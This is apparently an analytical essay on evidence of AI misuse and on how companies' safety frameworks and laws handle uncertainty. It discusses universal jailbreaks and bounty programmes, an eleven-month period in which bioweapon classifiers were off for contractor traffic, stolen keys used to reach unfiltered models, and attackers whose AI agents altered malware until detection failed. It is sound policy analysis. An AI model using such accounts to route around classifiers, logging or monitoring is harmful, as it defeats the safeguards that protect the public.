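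The laboratory trial of mid-2025 partly supports both positions. Most participants failed even though they could consult models for eight weeks, so a single session would probably have helped them even less. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had gone wrong when choosing materials and a method, before any difficult handwork, and one correct answer could prevent that kind of mistake. A trained biologist would probably know which question to ask, but a beginner might not. The sustained-help assumption is therefore fairly convincing for novices and much weaker for skilled attackers, who need less help in total and are better at recognising a bad answer.

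The bounty programme has a similar limitation. It is a reasonable way to look for universal jailbreaks, but hackers may test only the eight set questions. They can't earn a bounty for a trick that works only on some other question, even though such a trick is all that an attacker with one specific problem needs.

Even for universal jailbreaks, the absence of a successful attack shows only that the safeguards held against the people who tried. thezvi notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute appears to find new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do, and he doubts that the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. Testing by a hundred hackers a month is useful, but their failures are weak evidence of what a better-funded team could do. Criminals might also pay more than $45,000 for a jailbreak, and Anthropic says it watches for signs that jailbreaks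 are worth more elsewhere than in its programme.

The company also considered attackers who find their own jailbreak, buy one, abuse an exemption or steal the model. It judged all of these less likely than the use of a publicly known jailbreak, though it accepted that an attacker could plausibly find a new one alone. It argued, for example, that a black-market seller would have to deal only with buyers who would not report the jailbreak to claim the bounty. These arguments are plausible, but the company gave no numbers to support them, and they all concern ways of defeating or evading safeguards that are switched on.

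### Eleven months without classifiers

In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic wrote that it expected periods when the classifiers were down to be rare, and that such a period would be somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak. One such period had already been going on for nine months. The company disclosed it in August 2026, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the details.

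Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses this work to improve the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, five times as many as the largest official exemption allowed, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside firms had recruited and vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it worries about. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job there testing the models for dangerous answers.

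The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. Layers of protection are most valuable when they fail independently. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in 100 and a later check of the logs misses one in 100 of those, only one in 10,000 escapes both, but a single setting that disables both layers removes all of that protection.

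After discovering the gap, Anthropic used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to search for harmful biology in everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers had tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations containing information that could be used for good or harm, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason again depends on the assumption that an attacker needs sustained help.

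The review is good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but it could have missed a careful individual. A job testing the models would have been the best cover, because dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work. If one such person had written five of the 378 exercise transcripts, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 34 percent chance of including any of them. Even if the sample had included one, the reader might have mistaken it for ordinary testing. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful questions, including deliberately disguised ones.

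Even a perfect review would not have restored confidence, because it could have shown only that nobody had exploited this particular gap. Anthropic had been wrong about where its safeguards were running for almost a year without noticing. It wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic regularly sent identical test requests through Amazon's, Google's and its own platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests could find faults only on those platforms, and the February report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

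A small gap in coverage can matter more than the classifiers' accuracy. Suppose 2 percent of dangerous requests arrive by a route that the classifiers don't cover, and the classifiers miss 0.1 percent of the others. About 2.1 percent then get through. Cutting the classifiers' miss rate to 0.01 percent would reduce this only to about 2.01 percent. An attacker who knew of the uncovered route would use it every time. thezvi thinks Anthropic was right to worry most about other mistakes of this kind. He writes that if someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them.

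Anthropic accordingly raised its rating of the risk from its models in February from very low to low. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), the current rating is "low but not negligible". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the change a quiet retroactive downgrade. The rating rose because the company learned that it knew less about its safeguards than it had believed, which is a legitimate reason to raise a risk estimate. It had found no new evidence that anyone had tried to make a weapon or that the models were more dangerous than it had thought.

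A second incident on the same platforms shows a weakness in rapid response. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and were using models for unauthorised purposes. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. When a company takes weeks to discover a problem, cutting its response time from 90 minutes to ten would barely shorten an attacker's access.

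The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable. Rivals haven't necessarily had fewer failures, and Anthropic says it disclosed its own partly so that other developers would look for similar ones. Anthropic's evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that an untrained person using the ordinary product will have difficulty getting months of help with a biological weapon. It doesn't set a numerical upper limit on misuse, because nobody knows how many requests reach the models by other routes.

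### Misuse that companies have caught

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's model did most of the tactical work, and the attackers made only a few important decisions themselves. They broke into a few of the targets. The model made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

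This campaign proved that attackers could delegate most of an operation to a commercial model. It is much weaker evidence about uplift. A well-funded spy agency can attack thirty organisations without AI, and nobody outside the group knows how many it would otherwise have attacked, how many people it would have needed, or how often it would have succeeded. The model may have made attacks more successful, more frequent or only cheaper, and each would affect the expected harm differently.

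Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic found the November campaign's approach among every class of cyberattacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of it.

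One case involved a group whose methods and choice of targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, many of them connected with Ukraine or with military drones. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to alter the software until they no longer did. Attackers normally have to spend time and money responding to each new detection, so automating this work makes detection a less effective defence. If other groups do the same, forecasters who rely on past losses may underestimate future ones.

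Other cases involved criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. An affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Human teams have also carried out large thefts of this kind, but AI probably increased the number of victims and the speed of the attack, two of the factors that determine harm.

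In one set of intrusions, an attacker stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anyone monitoring that account would have seen requests from an apparently legitimate business. Investigators can therefore misjudge intent even with an account's full history if someone else has taken over the account.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It says some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but the investigators had no control group of similar criminals working without the model. They could also study only the people they caught, some of whom were careless. One ShinyHunters suspect exposed his own server's address. More disciplined criminals may use the models differently, and the company is less likely to catch them.

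### Biology cases without a known intent

The biology cases in the September report are harder to interpret because Anthropic could see what the users were working on but could not tell whether they intended harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five case studies involving working scientists, whose subjects included bird flu, the family of viruses that causes smallpox, and toxins from venom. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

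In May 2026, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project sought changes that would make the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but could also make the virus more dangerous. The company became more suspicious because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

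The location is relevant evidence but far from conclusive. Armies also study infectious diseases to protect their soldiers, and a weapons programme could use a civilian university as cover. Evading regional restrictions is ambiguous too, because an ordinary scientist in a blocked country has to do it to use the model at all. An investigator with a complete grant application has far more context than a classifier with a single question, but may still be unable to determine intent. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic blocked the activity without waiting for certainty and banned the accounts.

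A separate search gives some idea of how common such research is. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Scripps News describes all of them as potentially concerning, but the report's own description, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), is milder: "most of them ordinary civilian science, but some with notable dual-use potential". The difference matters for forecasting, because 35 mostly harmless research projects could include no weapons projects at all.

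This search is still more useful for estimating a rate than the five case studies, because it covered a defined group of users over a defined period. If Anthropic repeated the same search every month, it could see whether the number of worrying projects was rising. However, the search would miss scientists who successfully hid their affiliation, and those with the most to hide would presumably try hardest to hide it.

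The cases also involve a different kind of person from the one in the February argument. According to the September report, Anthropic designed the safeguards on older models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because it believed those models could not meaningfully help experts with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for today's models. A scientist at a well-equipped institute doesn't need months of basic instruction, so the assumption that users would need sustained help provides little reassurance about such people.

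### What other companies report

OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods rather than to gain new abilities. Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 after studying how government-backed hackers used its Gemini models. That November, it described malware, some of it still experimental, that used a language model while running.

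Anthropic's 2026 report is much more pessimistic, but that doesn't show that its models are easier to misuse. Models in 2026 are more capable than those in 2025, and each company decides what to investigate and which cases to publish. A company may also find more misuse because it searches more thoroughly.

Google's security staff also investigate break-ins at other organisations, so they can start with a victim and work back to the model. In 2025 this led them to discover that Russian state hackers were using software that relied on an open-weight Chinese model. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't discover such a case by watching its own users. Investigations that start with victims can find some of this misuse, but only if the attackers leave traces of the model.

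### From cases to rates

A single well-documented case refutes a claim that nobody uses a model for a certain kind of crime. A series of reports can show that a method has spread from spies to ordinary criminals, or that attackers have begun to delegate more of their work to models. Defenders can act on this information without knowing how common the method is. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so the number of cases in each area doesn't show how often that kind of misuse occurs.

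Even a complete list of detected cases could mislead readers about whether misuse is rising or falling. Suppose a company detects 10 percent of 1,000 cases of serious fraud in one year. The next year there are 500 cases, but the company has improved its monitoring and detects 30 percent of them. It would report an increase from 100 cases to 150, even though fraud had fallen by half.

Overall enforcement figures avoid the problem of selecting cases, but they combine very different things. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The company bans accounts for breaking any of several sets of rules, including those on which countries it serves, so many of these users may have intended no harm. One person can also open hundreds of accounts, so a few persistent spammers could raise the total.

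Figures for a specific offence are easier to interpret. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 concerned files that matched known abuse images. These files existed before users shared them, so the reports are reliable evidence of a serious crime but not of what the model helped anyone create. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for unknown material. That number depends on both the classifier's sensitivity and what users do.

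AI companies could try a method that investigators in other fields use to estimate how many cases they miss. Suppose a developer identifies 40 criminal groups that used its model, and an outside security firm independently identifies 50. If ten groups appear on both lists, the developer found 20 percent of the firm's groups. If it also found about 20 percent of all groups, its 40 suggest a total of 200, including 120 that neither has found. Such overlaps occur. For example, Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's techniques in July 2026. But companies share tips, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate would also leave out groups skilled enough to avoid both investigators.

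Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no cases of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Safeguards may be part of the reason, since Anthropic says they greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. But Mythos Preview was released only in April 2026, to a limited group, and Mythos 5 followed in June, so criminals had little time or opportunity to use such models during the period the report covers. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. Until a new model has been widely available for a while, the absence of detected misuse is weak evidence of how well its safeguards work.

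### Counting software flaws

Statistics on software security don't depend on which cases an AI company decides to publish, but they are easy to misread. Suppose researchers record 50,000 software flaws in one year and, with the help of AI, 100,000 in the next. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400, although the constant share might suggest that the danger has not changed.

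But if the total grows and the share exploited stays constant, attackers exploit more flaws. In this example, they exploit 700 in the first year and 1,400 in the second. A company's security staff have to deal with all of those, and the company is no safer because researchers also found tens of thousands of flaws that nobody exploited.

Such an increase would not measure AI misuse directly. Many of the people who use AI to find flaws are trying to fix them, and each discovery gives defenders a chance to act first. Once a flaw is published, attackers may exploit it without using AI themselves, because they know where to look. If AI helped only defenders, one might expect the share of known flaws that are exploited to fall as defenders found more. A steady share would suggest that attackers had kept pace, though it might also mean that the new flaws were about as attractive to attackers as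 the old ones. These figures also leave out the number of victims, which can range from one company to thousands for a single flaw.

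## What safety frameworks say about uncertainty

When a company decides whether to release a model, it rarely has a decisive trial, an agreed estimate of the risk or a full record of past misuse. Its safety framework has to set out in advance how the company will decide without them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have all published frameworks that handle this differently. Some of their promises are specific enough for outsiders to check, while others leave nearly everything to the company's judgement.

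### Thresholds that a company cannot rule out

The most cautious approach is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless the company can show that it hasn't. If testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, a company taking this approach would add stronger safeguards, even though it would not need them in seven out of ten such cases. A company that waits for proof of danger would release the same model with ordinary safeguards.

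The clearest statement of this approach is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European law. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. It did the same in August 2026 with its forthcoming model Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

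But the sentence in the framework describes what OpenAI has done, as an example of caution, and doesn't promise that the company will always do it. OpenAI doesn't state how unlikely a crossing must be before it counts as ruled out. It decides by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A team that required 99 percent confidence and one that required only 80 percent could both follow the framework, although the second would accept twenty times the chance of being wrong.

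OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, a position Barnett and Thiergart argued for in 2024. It also says that some quick tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. These statements are hard to reconcile because, if every test gives only a lower bound, a low score can't rule anything out unless OpenAI also assumes something about how much more an attacker could get from the model. OpenAI mentions safety margins for this purpose but doesn't say how large they are.

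### Early warnings and safety margins

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels", at which a model could become dangerous, and planned early warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reached them. How far the alert threshold must be below the critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. For example, if the critical level were a score of 80, models gained up to 5 points a month and tests took place every three months, the threshold would have to be 65. If progress then sped up to 7 points a month, a model could score 64 in one test and 85 in the next, passing both the alert threshold and the critical level between tests.

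This approach commits the company to testing regularly and to preparing a response when a model reaches the alert threshold, but the company decides where to set that threshold. The example also assumes a known score at which a model becomes dangerous. Nobody knows that score, because high scores on written tests have poorly predicted how much a model helps novices in the laboratory.

Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, models received a deeper assessment of specific dangers if they did well enough on "leading indicators", its term for results on benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. This saves effort but could miss a model with modest general ability and unusual skill in biology. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 avoids this problem by rating each area of risk separately, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

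Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective computing power (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods), between the models it had tested and a dangerous level. The company dropped that figure in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluation is not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. This is probably true, but it supports a generous buffer at least as much as it supports having none. Since then, the company has asked its staff for informal estimates of how further progress would change test results.

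### Thresholds in words

Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither company says how much help is significant or meaningful. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the factor of 1.42 from the laboratory trial is enough to meet either threshold.

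Thresholds described in words last longer than test scores, because models soon saturate a benchmark but a company can keep asking whether a novice could make a weapon. They can also be fairly concrete. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, meaning those whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier. The test is whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not get harder to reach as rivals improve. Nobody can safely run this experiment, so whether a model has reached the threshold remains a matter of judgement.

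OpenAI's framework sets a numerical threshold for the size of a harm but not for its probability. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of such harm for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

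xAI has been an exception. In August 2025 it set a numerical condition for release, which was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Outsiders could check this with their own set of requests, which is more than most frameworks allow. But the number says little about harm. If a model answered 5 percent of such requests at random, someone who made 50 requests would have a 92 percent chance of at least one answer. A precise threshold is only as good as its connection to the danger, and xAI chose something easy to measure.

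### Whether a model "uniquely" enables a threat

Meta's February 2025 framework began with catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing the model. A model that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario would count as high risk, and Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk.

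Meta's commitment to stop development is one of the strongest in any framework, but the word "uniquely" makes it depend on what other companies have done. If two companies finished equally dangerous models in the same month, then on a strict reading neither model would uniquely enable an attack, because the attacker could use the other, and neither company would have to stop. The high-risk category might still cover both models if Meta measured uplift against a world without them. If Meta instead counted the rival's model among the tools attackers already had, the high-risk category would not apply either.

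The word reflects the sensible idea that a model adds little by repeating widely available information. Meta could have kept that idea and avoided most of the difficulty by comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as textbooks and search engines, instead of with other models.

### A "strong argument" in place of fixed tests

Anthropic has moved furthest from basing decisions on test scores. Its 2023 policy relied on predefined tests. In 2024 it replaced these with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a threshold, because predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. Since February 2026 its standard has been a "strong argument". For known chemical and biological weapons, this should be an argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using a developer's products or by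 stealing its model.

An argument can combine evidence that no single score can, such as a trial of written plans, a bug bounty and the behaviour of earlier models. The company must also explain why the evidence supports its conclusion. The weakness is that nobody can tell beforehand which arguments will count as strong. Anthropic admits that organisations may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and it would prefer third parties to judge such arguments for the whole industry.

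For now, Anthropic mostly judges its own risk assessments. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. An outside review is required only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing only the weapons thresholds would not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request one at any time.

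The policy also separates what Anthropic recommends to the industry from what it plans to do itself. The "strong argument" standard is one of the recommendations. For known weapons, Anthropic says it expects to meet the standard continuously and promises to keep safeguards at least as robust as ASL-3. Its commitment is weakest for novel weapons, the threat it is least sure about. It promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers about them. It does not say in that part of the policy that it expects to meet the standard.

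### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision drew particular attention at the time, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

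The duty to announce the change is valuable because it would at least inform the public. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI could easily argue that loosening a safeguard adds little to the overall risk when attackers can already use a worse-protected model, so the clause may allow considerable loosening in practice.

Anthropic's policy has no clause that loosens particular safeguards, but its promises to delay its most capable models apply only in two competitive situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. The present looks more like a third situation than either of these, with several companies close together and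 at least one of them careless. The policy doesn't promise a delay in that situation, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

Critics say that rules of this kind let risk rise gradually. Suppose each company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5 percent. After twenty releases, the risk could be about 2.7 times as high (1.05²⁰), even if every company followed the rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time.

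The companies reply that one careful developer can't lower the total risk by holding back. Anthropic has also added some protection against creep. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic defends a release partly on the grounds that it adds little risk, the company must explain how its safeguards compare with those of rivals, what benefits justify the release, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the trust must both approve. These rules make creep visible and somewhat harder, but they don't set a level at which it has to stop. The companies' reply, even if correct, doesn't show that such a level is unnecessary.

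### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, published its policy on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, the company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The policy also refers to *red lines*, levels of danger the company considers unacceptable.

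| Tier | Ability in a given area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee; a phased release to be considered |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for other high tiers, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

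Filters on DeepSeek's own website don't apply to a downloaded model, so the company promises in its policy to test candidates without them. It also approves the online service and the weights separately, so it can offer a model on its own computers while keeping the weights private. At L3, those who want to publish must show a sufficient margin. If they can't, DeepSeek may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

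ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek uses expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margins. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and an international discussion that is still new. The documentation for each model will state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the model, but outsiders may not be able to check how close the model came to a red line.

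A more serious gap in L1 is that it has no upper limit. Suppose experts agreed that a score of 80 on some test of biological skill marked a red line, and another company published the weights of a model that scored 85. A DeepSeek model that scored 84 would then fall into L1, which requires no red-line analysis. The least careful publisher of open weights would therefore set the standard for DeepSeek too, although DeepSeek could fairly reply that its model would add little once anyone could download the other one, which nobody can recall. The Bulgarian article cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent.

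### No guarantees, and promises to revise

Anthropic qualifies its promise about known weapons by saying that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". A guarantee would not be believable, given how often testers have found new jailbreaks, but Anthropic's policy contains no alternative to one. An engineer who can't guarantee that a bridge will survive every flood can still state which flood it should survive. Similarly, a developer could state how many days a year it expects a universal jailbreak to be public. Anthropic made such a prediction in 2025, but outside its policy.

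The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 version of that policy. It says the new structure is more sensible, but the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, so the policy isn't much of a commitment. Without a required level of assurance, a reader can see which safeguards a company may install but not when it has installed enough.

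OpenAI now says that when it accepts a residual risk, it records why the risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This deals with uncertainty better than a disclaimer does. For example, a company might write that its decision assumes no public universal jailbreak will last more than a week. If one then lasted a month, the company would need to reconsider the decision. The benefit to the public depends on OpenAI publishing these records, which it does not promise to do in that passage.

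Every company also reserves the right to change its framework. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Microsoft promised in 2025 to discuss possible improvements every six months. DeepSeek will review its policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Much of the existing text dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

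Safety frameworks have to change to stay useful, but a company has the strongest reason to move a threshold when a model is about to reach it, which is also when the threshold matters most. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic keeps such a log, and its board has to approve changes. It also says it will try not to lower its safety goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

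### What the law requires

European law deals with uncertainty most directly. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so a developer can't ignore a likely form of abuse just because it has forbidden that use. A developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which they may express in words, scores or numbers. They then have to apply a safety margin in case models improve after the assessment, tests fail to bring out everything a model can do, or people get around the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must reduce them before going ahead.

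The code lets each signatory define "acceptable" and choose the size of the margin. It requires companies to give the European AI Office their reasons, so a regulator sees more than the public does. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to both companies.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds, assesses them and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith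 that were reasonable at the time.

Under the law, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion covers information available in books or on websites, but a developer can't use it just because a competitor's model would give the same answers.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have given courts a standard of acceptable risk, though a vague one, and neither state now has such a standard.

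These laws make a company's own commitments partly enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Unfortunately, lawyers will probably advise companies to promise an "appropriate" margin rather than one of a definite size, because the vaguer promise is very hard to break.

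### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to immature science, since competitors had already adopted better practices.

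The gap between the median and this best possible score was largest for governance (a median of 20 percent against 75), where companies can copy independent audits and risk officers from banks. It was smallest for risk analysis and evaluation (17 against 39), where even the best companies did badly. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. OpenAI was surprised by how people abused GPT-3, which suggests that failing to look for unidentified risks matters for misuse.

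The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is. They also reflect the researchers' view of what a framework should contain. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that argues for numerical risk estimates, and their criteria include a stated probability and severity of harm. A company that omits these numbers because it thinks they are misleading will lose points. The results also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, OpenAI's governance framework and DeepSeek's policy. In their 2026 report for governments, Bengio and colleagues, who had no scoring scheme to defend, also noted the lack of numerical thresholds.

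### Unreasonable confidence and the case for numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, criticizes frameworks for implying unreasonable confidence. A promise to add certain safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability works only if the company notices the ability in time, has the safeguards ready, and is right that they will be enough. Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 paper, written at MIRI, gives reasons to doubt that a company will notice in time. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractors' traffic are a reason to doubt that a company will be right about its safeguards.

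Defenders of frameworks can answer that a conditional promise doesn't require forecasting when a danger will arrive, and that frameworks allow for inconclusive tests by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't settle whether it has. A company that hosts its model can also tighten safeguards after a mistake. These are good answers for most misuse of hosted models, where a late response still prevents later harm. They are much weaker for open weights and for a single attack that could kill millions. Saying that a framework guarantees nothing doesn't really answer MIRI's objection either, because a company that admits it might be wrong and then releases the model has still acted on its confidence.

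One remedy would be to set a numerical limit on tolerable risk and base decisions on it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI considered such risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds, since people care about a model's capabilities only because of the harm they may lead to, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

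Righetti's estimate of the risk of lone attackers starting an epidemic shows how a capability threshold could be derived from a tolerated increase in risk. His central values imply a yearly risk of about 0.17 percent without the AI. Suppose a government will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points. If a model changed only the chance of success in the laboratory, and by the same factor for everyone, it could multiply that chance by about 1.6 before reaching that limit. Testers could then look for that threshold in a trial, and critics could see where it came from.

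The same calculation supports GovAI's caution. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the risk without the AI runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. At the lower end, a model could multiply the chance of success by 6 before reaching the limit, and at the upper end by only 1.07. A company could choose a convenient value in that range and present the resulting threshold as scientific.

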